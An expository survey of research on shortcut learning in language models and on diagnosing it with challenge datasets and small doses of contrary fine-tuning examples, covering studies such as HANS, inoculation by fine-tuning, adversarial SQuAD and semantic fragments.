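# Using contrary training data to test what language models have learned

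## Shortcuts, challenge datasets and the idea of adding contrary examples

A language model is a neural network trained on text. Like any system that learns from examples, it can get right answers by following a rule that nobody intended. Researchers who suspect such a rule can train the model on a few examples where the rule gives the wrong answer, called contrary examples or counterexamples, and measure how many it takes to change the model's answers. Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used models that newer ones have long surpassed, so their figures are evidence about how the method works, not about what current models can do.

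Most of the models in those experiments learned in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a very large body of text through a task that needs no human labels, such as filling in masked words. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task. BERT, a 2018 model that appears in much of this literature, went through both stages.

In natural language inference (NLI), a common fine-tuning task, a model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. "The lawyer followed the judge" does not entail "the judge followed the lawyer", although the two sentences contain exactly the same words. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, use this pair to illustrate a failure that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) had measured in *Right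 for the Wrong Reasons*. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 NLI training examples, and it scored about 84% on MNLI's own test set. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. It labelled them as entailment, as one would expect of a system that checks only whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

Checking for shared words is a shortcut, a rule that works on most of the training data but fails when an incidental pattern in that data is absent. The pattern probably comes from how people made the data. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) report evidence that the paid workers who write entailment datasets often produce an entailed sentence by deleting words from the premise, so shared words and entailment tend to occur together. They list other shortcuts,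 such as answering "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears, or picking an answer by its position in a passage.

An ordinary test set will not expose any of this, because its examples come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same patterns. Researchers therefore build challenge datasets, designed so that a model will fail if it relies on a suspected shortcut or lacks the skill being tested. The swapped pairs come from one such dataset, HANS.

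### What a wrong answer can mean

A failure on a challenge dataset is hard to interpret, because quite different causes produce the same score.

Models may rarely have been penalised during training for using the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, fewer than one in a thousand of the whole set. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" / "I care"), so a model could get them right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

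A model may also fail because it cannot represent the feature that matters. Another system in the same study, the Decomposable Attention model, receives no information about word order, so it cannot distinguish "the lawyer followed the judge" from "the judge followed the lawyer", and no additional training data would help. BERT does receive word order, and other work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some distinction between subject and object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT's failure came mostly from the training data. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because it rests on BERT's performance on another task.

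The test itself may also be at fault. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) examined a challenge dataset meant to test reasoning about numbers and found that three simple rules could get more than 80% of it right, so a good score on it is not evidence that a model can do arithmetic. A test can also be too hard or too ambiguous for a low score to count against a model, so researchers usually check it by giving it to people. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate when the right answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%), whereas the models nearly always answered "entailment". So the questions are somewhat hard for people, but people do not seem to fail them in the same way the models do.

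Liu and colleagues call the first two possibilities dataset weakness and model weakness, and note that both can hold at once. Further training can at least partly separate them, which a single score cannot do. Adding relevant examples should help if the original data lacked them, but not if the model cannot represent the feature.

### Why the data leave the rule open

More generally, a high score does not identify the rule a network has learned, because several rules can fit the same data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images perfectly, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use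 position, and its accuracy fell to chance on new images where position no longer predicted the object. Nothing in the training images showed that shape was the intended rule, and more images of the same kind would not have shown it either.

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, describe a learner who sees a blue triangle and hears that it is a "blick". The learner may conclude that the word means "triangle" or that it means "blue object", and the example supports both equally. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is its preference among rules that fit the training data equally well. Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and Desjardins quote, is broader and covers every basis for choosing one generalization over another except fit with the examples. "Preference" here means only that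 training tends to end at one rule rather than the other.

An inductive bias can come from a network's design or from its earlier training, and the second source makes the idea useful for studying language models. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats the pretrained model as the learner and the fine-tuning data as what it learns from. If two models of the same design are fine-tuned on the same data, which fit more than one rule, and they learn different rules, the difference must come from their earlier training or from random variation between runs. Careful studies therefore repeat the training several times.

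### Four kinds of example

Finding out which rule a model has learned requires examples on which the candidate rules give different labels. Lovering and colleagues define two features. The target feature, *t*, determines the correct label. The spurious feature, *s*, is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0) in an example *x*, which gives four possible combinations, and the correct label is *t*(*x*). In the NLI case, *t* is whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and *s* is whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

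| Kind of example | Premise / hypothesis | *t* | *s* | Correct answer | Answer by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | The judge was followed by the lawyer. / The lawyer followed the judge. | 1 | 1 | entailment | entailment |
| Neither feature | The lawyer followed the judge. / The doctor slept. | 0 | 0 | no entailment | no entailment |
| Spurious only | The lawyer followed the judge. / The judge followed the lawyer. | 0 | 1 | no entailment | entailment (wrong) |
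| Target only | The lawyer followed the judge. / Somebody followed the judge. | 1 | 0 | entailment | no entailment (wrong) |

The rules agree on the upper two rows, so training data made up only of these rows are ambiguous, and adding more of them will not favour one rule over the other. The lower two rows are disambiguating data. Researchers can use them as test questions to see which rule the model follows, or as contrary examples by adding them to the training set with their correct labels.

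It matters which of the lower rows the added examples come from. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, call the two features "strong" and "weak". They point out that spurious-only examples are often easy to make, since a sentence template can produce thousands of swapped pairs, while entailed pairs with little shared vocabulary usually need a human writer. Most applied work has therefore added spurious-only examples. These count against the shortcut but do not fully single out the target rule, because a model that answers "entailment" only when *both* features are present gets every example in the first three rows right and fails only in the fourth.

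Scoring needs the same care, because a model that always answers "no entailment" gets a perfect score on spurious-only examples. Anyone who looked at that score alone would think the model no longer relied on the shortcut. Jha and colleagues therefore score all four kinds of examples separately.

### Two ways to add them

Retraining a model on many contrary examples does not tell us much about what it had already learned, because it can learn a lot from the new examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 examples built on the HANS templates to MNLI, about 8% of MNLI's size, and most of their models then did well on HANS. They left open how many contradicting examples it takes. Later designs measure that number, the dose.

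Liu and colleagues introduced inoculation by fine-tuning, which adds the contrary examples after training. They start with a model that was trained on the original data and performs badly on a challenge dataset. They train it further on a small number of challenge examples, then test it again on both the original and the challenge data. Repeating this from the same starting point with more examples each time gives two dose-response curves, which plot accuracy on each test against the number of added examples. If the challenge curve climbs steeply while the original one stays level, the likely fault was a gap in the original data. A flat challenge curve suggests a weakness in the model. If accuracy on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict, and the reason needs further study.

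The other design mixes the contrary examples in from the start. The experimenter replaces a share of an ambiguous training set with disambiguating examples before fine-tuning a pretrained model on it. Warstadt and colleagues used shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and Lovering and colleagues went as high as 50%. The curve plots the share against a measure of which rule the model follows, such as its error on spurious-only test examples. When the share is zero, the fine-tuning data give no reason to choose either rule, so the outcome directly reflects the model's inductive bias. The rest of the curve shows how strong that bias is. For example, two models may both follow the shortcut at zero, but one may switch at 0.1% while the other still follows the shortcut at 1%.

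The two designs measure slightly different things. A model that receives contrary examples after training already uses the shortcut, so its curve depends partly on how easily further training can change a rule it has learned. In the mixed design, both rules are available from the start and the model has not yet adopted either. Both designs rely on an argument from quantity. A hundred sentence pairs are too few to teach a network English syntax from nothing, so if a hundred are enough to make it take account of who followed whom in sentences unlike those it has just seen, it must already have had most of what it needed. The test sentences have to differ from the added examples because a model can also pick up some regularity peculiar to those examples.

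### Representing a feature and using it

A probing classifier is a more direct way to look for a feature inside a model. It is a small separate model that takes the network's internal representation of a sentence, a list of numbers, and learns to predict some property of the sentence, such as which noun is the subject. If it predicts well on new sentences, the representation contains that information. Lovering and colleagues cite work that recovered semantic roles, roughly who did what to whom, from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. Distinguishing the lawyer's role from the judge's requires exactly this information, but BERT fine-tuned on MNLI still failed every swapped pair.

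McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, found the same split in much smaller networks, which they trained to turn statements into questions. The networks had to turn "my walrus can giggle" into "can my walrus giggle?". Two rules fit such examples: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "my walrus that will eat can giggle", where the correct question begins with "can" but the first-auxiliary rule puts "will" at the front. Most LSTMs, a common type of network, followed the first-auxiliary rule. Yet probing classifiers could identify the main auxiliary from those networks' representations fairly easily, so the information was available even though the networks' answers did not depend on it.

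A probing classifier can find a feature that the network doesn't use, because the classifier is trained on labels for that feature, while the network was trained only on labels for its task, which it could predict from the shortcut. Representing a feature is necessary for using it but not sufficient. Warstadt and colleagues therefore begin with control tasks that check whether a model can learn each feature on its own, and compare preferences only between features that pass. Training on contrary examples tests whether the model uses a feature, because the test is based on the model's own answers. Its drawback is that, unlike probing, it changes the model being tested.

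### Where the method came from

The method draws on both language processing and linguistics. Language processing researchers had long written test sentences to catch particular weaknesses (Lovering and colleagues cite a collection from 1996). A wave of challenge datasets around 2017 and 2018 revealed many failures, but the field had no agreed way to interpret them, and Liu and colleagues set out to solve that problem. The ambiguous training set comes from linguistics. Chomsky argued that children seldom if ever hear the sentences that would decide between the two question rules above, yet all learn the one based on sentence structure, so they must have an innate constraint that favours it. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and others have disputed both its premise and its conclusion. McCoy, Frank and Linzen created the same situation for neural networks by withholding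 the deciding questions from training. *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias* (Wilson, 2006) had already used this approach in experiments with people. Wilson exposed participants to a made-up pattern in which a "k" sound became "ch" before the vowel of "cape", and tested whether they would extend it to the vowel of "keep". They did, but people who learned the pattern with "keep" did not extend it to "cape". This asymmetry matches the sound patterns of the world's languages, and participants could not have learned it from the training examples. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues combined Wilson's ambiguous training set with Liu and colleagues' idea of adding a small number of contrary examples.

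## Fine-tuning a trained model on a few challenge examples

Before there was an agreed way to test models by retraining them on a few contrary examples, an experiment on reading comprehension showed how such retraining can mislead. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Many models seemed to pick whichever sentence shared the most words with the question, so Jia and Liang added a distractor sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembles the question but does not answer it. When the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the distractor is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

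The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. Human scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the experimenters picked distractors at random rather than for their effect on a particular model.

Jia and Liang then generated a distractor for every training example and trained a model called BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together. It scored 70.4 on paragraphs with distractors, against 34.8 for a BiDAF trained on the original data alone, and lost less than a point on ordinary questions. Most of the improvement disappeared when they made two superficial changes to the test, moving the distractor to the start of the paragraph and taking its false answers from a different list. The model trained with distractors now scored 39.2, against 34.3 for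 the one trained without them. The model trained with distractors had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes this failure to the uniformity of the added examples, and reports that more varied distractors gave more robust models.

BiDAF had one altered example for every original one. The method of Liu and colleagues uses far fewer.

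### The procedure

Researchers take a model that has finished training on the original dataset, train it further on a few challenge examples, and test it on both datasets before and after. Each dataset has separate training and test portions. The performance gap is the model's original score minus its challenge score before the further training. The further training stops when the model's score on the original development set (data held back for monitoring training) has not improved for five epochs (passes through the training examples).

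Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 1,000 challenge examples, with each larger sample containing all the smaller ones. If they had drawn each sample separately, a rise in performance between 50 and 100 examples might have meant only that the second sample happened to contain better examples.

"Fine-tuning" here means a second round of training on the same task. The study's four main models (ESIM and Decomposable Attention for NLI, BiDAF and QANet for reading comprehension) were built for their tasks and were not pretrained the way BERT was. The original experiments therefore test what a model got from its design and from MNLI or SQuAD. They do not directly test what a language model learns from general text, although later researchers applied the same steps to pretrained models.

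The name comes from medicine, with the model as the patient and the challenge examples as a small dose of the pathogen. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a similarly named but different technique, which elicits an unwanted trait during training to suppress it afterwards.

### Three outcomes

Liu and colleagues number the three clear results.

- **Outcome 1: the gap closes** and the original score holds, which points to a lack of variety in the original training data.
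- **Outcome 2: neither score changes**, which points to a weakness in the model.
- **Outcome 3: the original score falls**, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two sets may have different proportions of each label, or one may contain a cue to the answer that the other lacks.

Results can also fall between these, and then they need closer analysis.

These outcomes do not prove the conclusions drawn from them. A closed gap shows that the model can now answer questions built like the added ones, but Rozen and colleagues objected in 2019 that it may still fail on other questions about the same phenomenon. A flat curve shows that this number of examples and this training routine did not work, but not that the model cannot learn the task. The third outcome is the most open to interpretation. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024), for example, treats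 it as a sign of overfitting to the added examples, whereas the original account also allows for faults in either dataset.

### The share of the gap closed

Raw scores are hard to compare across datasets, because some challenges cost a model forty points and others cost it three. It is easier to compare the share of the gap that fine-tuning closes:

share closed = (challenge score after − challenge score before) / (original score before − challenge score before)

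Suppose a model scores 80 on the original test and 50 on the challenge test, a gap of 30 points. After fine-tuning on 100 challenge examples, it scores 77 on the challenge test. It has gained 27 points, which closes 90% of the gap.

The formula leaves out the model's score on the original test after fine-tuning. In the invented example, the share of the gap closed is 90% whether the model still scores 79 on the original test or has dropped to 60, though the first result would be Outcome 1 and the second Outcome 3. So the share means little unless it is reported with the change in the original test score. The share is also unstable when the gap is small. If a model starts only 2.5 points lower on the challenge test, a one-point gain closes 40% of the gap, and a gain that small could easily be chance.

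Jia and Liang trained a new model from scratch, so their experiment was not inoculation. By the same calculation, retraining closed about 87% of the gap on the original kind of distractor and about 12% on the modified kind.

### Six challenge datasets

Five of the six challenges that Liu and colleagues examined are NLI "stress tests" from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). A program generated them, mostly by altering existing MNLI pairs. The sixth is the version of adversarial SQuAD whose distractors do not depend on the model under test.

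| Challenge | How the examples differ | Challenge score after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples; Decomposable Attention also recovers quickly | stays high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | as for word overlap | stays high |
| Spelling errors | a misspelled word in the hypothesis | little change in either model | unchanged |
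| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | little change in either model | unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | pairs that contain quantities | ESIM closes the whole gap with 100 examples, Decomposable Attention with 750 | falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a distractor at the end of the paragraph | BiDAF closes over 60% of the gap with 400 examples; QANet is similar | falls, by 7% for BiDAF |

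The word-overlap and negation results are the clearest cases of Outcome 1. A hundred examples amount to less than 0.03% of MNLI. Liu and colleagues conclude that these two tests exploit easily fixed gaps in the training data and do not show that the models are unable to capture meaning. That seems right, but the results do not show that the models now understand negation. Every altered hypothesis in the negation set ends with the same five words, so a model could recover by learning to ignore that phrase and might still answer "contradiction" when "not" or "never" appears elsewhere.

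The two flat results are less informative than they look. ESIM's initial gap on length mismatch was only 2.5 points, so there was little to recover. Oddly, the model quickly coped with a fixed phrase at the end of the hypothesis but not at the end of the premise, and Liu and colleagues do not explain why.

Difficulty with misspellings is more likely to be a real weakness. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), which ran tests of this kind on newer models, describes two ways of making the errors: swapping neighbouring letters in a word, and replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. The second turns "orders" into "ordets". A network that treats each word as a single unit cannot detect that the two spellings are similar. Liu and colleagues therefore built a version of ESIM that also reads each word letter by letter, but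 its curve was about as flat. They infer that the problem goes beyond how the model represents words. Alternatively, 1,000 examples may be too few to learn from because misspellings vary so much, whereas the tautologies repeat one phrase.

### What the numerical test was measuring

Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that ESIM had learned to reason about quantities from training on only 100 sentence pairs. In a typical pair, Tim has 350 pounds of cement in bags of 100, 50 and 25 pounds, and the model must decide whether he has less than 750 pounds. It could get the answers more easily by using three simple rules that the researchers found.

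The rules depend only on the phrases "more than" and "less than". The dataset has 7,596 pairs, a third of them with each label, and the rules apply in this order:

1. If neither phrase occurs anywhere in the pair, answer "contradiction". This covers 1,235 pairs and is right every time.
2. If either phrase occurs in the hypothesis, answer "neutral". This covers 2,664 pairs and is right for 2,532 of them, which are all the neutral pairs in the dataset.
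3. Otherwise one of the phrases is in the premise, and the answer is "entailment". This covers the remaining 3,697 pairs and is right for 2,466.

The rules get 6,233 pairs right, or about 82%, without comparing any two numbers. They may also explain why scores on the original data fell. Most ordinary sentence pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that applied the first rule to MNLI would label nearly all of them contradictions. Liu and colleagues showed that rules this simple were enough, but not that ESIM had learned these exact ones. They conclude more generally that when a model recovers easily on the challenge but does worse on the original data, the challenge probably tests one narrow aspect of a phenomenon rather than its full breadth.

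They suspect something similar of adversarial SQuAD, because the distractor always comes last. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this with ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model. They fine-tuned it on 700 adversarial examples, then tested it on the usual adversarial paragraphs and on copies with the sentences shuffled. The model closed about 67% of the gap, by the formula above, on the usual paragraphs and about 28% on the shuffled ones. A good part of the gain therefore seems to have depended on the distractor's position.

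Chen and Tanrikulu also tried choosing the examples on which the model's score had varied most during training. After fine-tuning on 500 of these, the model did better on both versions. They take this as evidence that the gains do not depend on position, but their figures only partly support this. Shuffling the sentences lowered the model's score by 2 points before fine-tuning and by more than 7 after fine-tuning on the chosen examples. They also do not describe setting aside any of their 1,787 adversarial examples for testing, so some of the improvement may come from questions the model had already trained on.

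### When the added examples have lopsided labels

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by its assumption that the labels in the challenge training data are reasonably balanced. If nearly all the examples have one label, the model can do well on the challenge by always giving that answer, and its score on the original test will drop sharply. This looks like Outcome 3 but reveals almost nothing about the phenomenon. Liu and colleagues left out a sixth stress test, on antonyms, because every example in it is a contradiction.

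The same problem may affect a later application to tables. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model of the same type as BERT, on InfoTabS, an NLI dataset in which the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia and the hypothesis is a sentence about it. They made one set of challenge examples by editing the hypothesis, for instance changing an album's length from 46 minutes to 56. They made another by editing the table so that it no longer matched the real world, to see whether the model would rely on the table or on what it had learned in pretraining. The hardest examples in each set were those where the edit reversed the correct answer.

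They then fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 300 examples of each kind. The scores below are accuracies in percent. The last two columns refer to challenge examples made from the standard test set.

| Added examples | Number | Standard test set | Answer reversed | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before edited hypotheses | 0 | 74.9 | 51.5 | 69.6 |
| Edited hypotheses | 100 | 67.4 | 57.9 | 65.7 |
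| Edited hypotheses | 300 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 66.3 |
| None, before edited tables | 0 | 74.9 | 44.0 | 69.7 |
| Edited tables | 100 | 69.7 | 50.4 | 75.0 |
| Edited tables | 300 | 67.3 | 52.1 | 74.2 |

In both experiments, the model improved on the reversed examples but got worse on the standard test set, which Gupta, Bhat and colleagues classify as Outcome 3. They conjecture that the model relies on cues in the original data that do not work on the challenge data, and vice versa. In the experiment with edited hypotheses, nearly all of the change occurred within the first 100 examples.

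The loss may also have occurred because the challenge sets lack one of InfoTabS's three labels. They contain no neutral examples, which were harder to edit reliably. A model fine-tuned only on entailments and contradictions may stop answering "neutral" and so lose accuracy on a standard test that includes neutral pairs. The paper also reports accuracy on unedited pairs with the neutral ones left out, which allows a partial check. After fine-tuning on 100 edited hypotheses, accuracy on these pairs fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, while accuracy on the full standard test set fell by more than 7 points. Most of the loss from edited hypotheses was therefore probably on neutral pairs. The missing label cannot fully explain the loss from edited tables, because accuracy on the unedited pairs without neutrals also fell, from 72.0% to 66.1%.

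Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, used the same dataset and type of model. They made five kinds of edit to the hypotheses (typing errors, negation, numbers, place names and paraphrase) and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 500 examples of each. Training on edited numbers raised accuracy on such edits from 67.2% to 85.4%. It also raised accuracy on edited place names from 70.2% to 83.0%, although the fine-tuning examples included none of these. Accuracy on the standard test set fell from 72.7% to 62.1%.

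In the paper's illustrations, changing a number or a place turns an entailed statement into a contradicted one. Both gains, and the loss on the standard test, might therefore come from the model answering "contradiction" more often. If so, the gain on place names doesn't show that the model had become better at checking details against the table. Counting the labels in each sample, and the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, would help to decide between the two explanations.

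The same study shows that the outcome can depend on the other examples in the fine-tuning sample, not only on the model and the challenge. When the sample contained 100 examples of each of the five kinds, also 500 in total, accuracy rose to 78.8% on edited numbers and 78.5% on place names, and accuracy on the standard test set fell only to 70.4%. A tester who fine-tuned on the number examples alone would have reported Outcome 3, but the result from the mixed sample is much closer to Outcome 1.

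### How the stopping rule can affect the result

Liu and colleagues used the score on the original development set to decide when to stop fine-tuning. Using the challenge score instead would require holding back more challenge examples, which would in effect add to the number the model learns from. They also wanted to check that the model did not completely forget the original task.

But the rule may end training too early. The model has already trained on the original data until its score there stopped rising, so that score may never improve during fine-tuning. If it doesn't, training ends after five epochs, even if the challenge score is still rising. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, also halves whenever the original score fails to improve. If that happens after every epoch, five epochs move the weights about as far as two epochs at the starting rate.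 A challenge that the model could have learned with longer training might then appear as Outcome 2.

Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by trying several starting learning rates, the largest at least a thousand times the smallest, because a high rate can change a model a great deal in one epoch. But for each sample size they report the best challenge score from any of the rates, which introduces a bias in the other direction. This favours rates that change the model a lot, and those are also likely to damage its original accuracy. If the original scores come from the same runs, some cases of Outcome 3 might have looked milder at a lower rate. Plotting both scores after every epoch, for each rate, would show how much these choices matter.

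### Counting the original score in the choice of model

Choosing the final model differently can address part of this. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, call their version "lossless inoculation". For each number of challenge examples, they fine-tune several copies of the model with different training settings and keep the copy with the highest average of its challenge and original scores.

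Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one copy scores 98 on the challenge and 60 on the original test, and another scores 92 and 83. A tester looking only at the challenge score would keep the first copy and report heavy damage to the original task. The averages are 79 and 87.5, so Richardson and colleagues would keep the second. The method's name is slightly too strong, because the average still allows a loss on the original task if the gain on the challenge is larger. They mention the stricter alternative of maximizing the challenge score among copies whose original score has not dropped far.

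Richardson and colleagues' challenges are "semantic fragments", small artificial subsets of English that a program generates from formal rules, which also determine the correct answers. Six cover elementary logic: negation, "and", quantifiers such as "everyone", counting, conditionals and comparatives. The other two cover monotonicity, which determines whether a sentence stays true when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. "All dogs danced" entails "all poodles danced" but not "all mammals danced". They fine-tuned on between 50 and 3,000 examples and, for the logic fragments, tested with names of people and places that differed from those in training.

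They also looked for shortcuts to the answers, like those that spoiled the numerical test. A simple network given only the hypothesis scored 49% on the logic fragments and 57% on monotonicity, compared with about 34% for always giving the most common label. So the fragments contain some cues unrelated to the reasoning, but this network still scored far below 100% with them.

| Model | Logic fragments after fine-tuning | Monotonicity after fine-tuning | Loss on MNLI |
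|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.3 points |
| ESIM | 86.4% | 96.5% | 5.9 points |
| Decomposable Attention | 71.7% | 93.5% | 6.7 points |

Before fine-tuning, BERT had averaged 47.3% on logic and 62.8% on monotonicity. Its result is close to a pure Outcome 1, though it took some searching because every model was sensitive to the learning rate. Copies with a poor average often forgot much of the original task. The older models forgot more of the original task as they learned, especially on comparatives, which typically ask whether Erik is taller than Gordon given several facts about other people's heights. Decomposable Attention never mastered these. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to its lack of information about word order, on which comparatives depend. The model's known design supports this diagnosis, as does its learning curve.

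The high scores at 3,000 examples are weaker evidence about what BERT had learned beforehand. Richardson and colleagues also trained models on the fragments without earlier NLI training. Nearly all of these models could master a fragment, although they then scored below chance on ordinary NLI tests. BERT could therefore have learned the fragments from the 3,000 examples alone. Richardson and colleagues left open how far models trained on such narrow material can generalize beyond it. As one encouraging sign, they report that BERT still did well on monotonicity questions when they replaced all the nouns and verbs with words absent from the fine-tuning examples.

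## Whether the model learned the phenomenon or only the added examples

When researchers fine-tune a model on some challenge examples and test it on others from the same dataset, the two sets share sentence patterns, vocabulary and any accidental clues. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argued in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a high score on such a test may mean only that the model has learned the dataset. They built their own challenge data so they could control how the test questions differed from the training examples.

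The study covers two kinds of inference, dative alternation and numerical comparison. Dative alternation is the switch between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The numerical pairs involve comparing quantities, such as inferring that a table with 3 apples on it has more than 2.

### Building the data from templates

Rozen and colleagues made templates from real sentences in the MNLI training data by replacing at least four phrases in each with blanks. They kept the words on which the inference depends. Crowd workers filled each blank separately, with phrases about as long as the originals. Combining the six fillings for each blank turned each template into hundreds of sentences with the same structure. The 28 dative templates produced about 91,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, and the 30 number templates produced about 602,000.

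A program wrote the hypotheses. In one dative example, the premise is that some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land. One entailed hypothesis is that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, and another leaves out Italy. The contradicted hypothesis leaves out the land, so the allies are promising to lend Italy itself. The dative examples include no neutral pairs. In a number example, the premise that a marriage lasted more than 7 years entails that it lasted more than 2, contradicts that it lasted less than 5, and is neutral on whether it lasted 8.

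The researchers could then vary one property at a time between training and test. They classified templates as simple, medium or complex by sentence length and by how deeply the key word sits in the grammatical structure. Simple sentences have fewer than 16 words and complex ones more than 25. The researchers could also change the main verb in the dative sentences or the range of the numbers.

### Results on the standard test

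Rozen and colleagues tested a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. It scored 84.66% on MNLI's development data but 50.78% on the dative pairs, where it labeled 99.92% of the entailed pairs correctly and 2.25% of the contradicted ones. Nearly all the words in the hypotheses also appear in the premises, so the word-overlap shortcut would produce this pattern. On the number pairs, BERT scored 39.77%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three equally common labels. It almost never answered "neutral".

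They then fine-tuned the model on new examples and tested it on templates that it had not seen in training. They repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data. With up to 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on contradicted pairs rose from near zero to about 90%, and accuracy on MNLI fell by about 2%. The number pairs took more training: the model seemed to have learned them after about 10,000 examples, and its accuracy was nearly perfect after 100,000, but its accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5%.

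Rozen and colleagues apply Liu and colleagues' standard and read both results as gaps in MNLI rather than weaknesses in BERT. That reading is a little generous for the result on numbers, because Liu and colleagues took a similar loss, 7% on SQuAD, as a sign that the challenge and the original data conflict.

### Results on the controlled splits

To test transfer between number ranges, Rozen and colleagues trained the model only on numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on that range, on 60 to 79 and on 200 to 299. The sentence templates were the same in training and test, so a failure could not come from unfamiliar syntax. They ran a similar test for datives with new verbs. They also tested transfer from simple to complex sentences on both kinds of inference.

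| Difference between training and test | Datives | Number pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New templates of similar complexity | about 90% on contradicted pairs | apparently learned after about 10,000 examples |
| Simple sentences in training, complex ones in the test | worse than after training on complex sentences | little loss: gaps of at most 3.2% after 3,000 examples |
| New verb, or new range of numbers | about as good as with the familiar verb | below 70% after 20,000 examples, and apparently no longer rising |

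The controlled test shows that adding many more number examples from one range does little to improve the model's performance on other ranges. This reverses the conclusion a researcher would have drawn from the standard test alone, which was that MNLI was at fault and needed more number examples. Rozen and colleagues suggest that the model mostly memorized particular pairs of numbers and which was larger. This is plausible, since the 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs. If the pairs were equally common, the model would have seen each one about 50 times in 20,000 examples.

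A score just under 70% may also overstate what transferred, because a rule that looks only at the phrases "more than" and "less than", and never compares the numbers, could score around 60%. It would answer "entailment" if the hypothesis repeats the premise's phrase or if only the hypothesis has one, "contradiction" if neither sentence has one, and "neutral" otherwise. By a rough count of the kinds of pair in the dataset, it would get all the entailed pairs right, about two thirds of the neutral ones and a few of the contradictions. The 60% figure assumes that the three labels are equally common.

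Rozen and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their conclusion that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. Training data limited to the numbers 30–49 are consistent with both a list of memorized pairs and a general rule for comparing numbers. BERT's failure shows that it tended to memorize pairs when trained on such data, but not that it could never learn the general rule.

Their own wider experiment gives some reason for doubt. It used numbers from 2 to 999, which form nearly a million ordered pairs, so 100,000 examples can cover only about a tenth of them. If the numbers were spread fairly evenly, a model with nearly perfect accuracy must have learned more than a list of pairs. It may have learned where each familiar number falls in the order. That would work for new pairs of familiar numbers but fail for numbers not in the training data, which fits both results.

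The controlled tests on datives are consistent with the first conclusion, that MNLI seems to lack suitable examples and BERT can learn from new ones. They also show that the added examples should include complex sentences, and that covering many different verbs matters much less.

Even this success may have a simpler explanation. In the example about Italy, both entailed hypotheses mention the land and the contradicted one does not. A model could therefore check whether the hypothesis mentions the thing being lent, without learning how the two constructions relate. This rule would work equally well for new verbs, and might be harder to apply in a long sentence. Rozen and colleagues generated their hypotheses the same way for every split, so their tests do not rule it out.

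### Choosing the added examples

Chen and Tanrikulu tried to improve transfer by choosing better training examples rather than by controlling the test. They call their method cartographic inoculation, after dataset cartography, a way of mapping how easily a model learns each example. They trained their question-answering model on adversarial SQuAD for five epochs, scored its answer to every question in each epoch, and selected the questions whose scores varied most. They then fine-tuned the original model for one epoch on the selected questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on a random sample and on a sample in which every paragraph contained a distractor.

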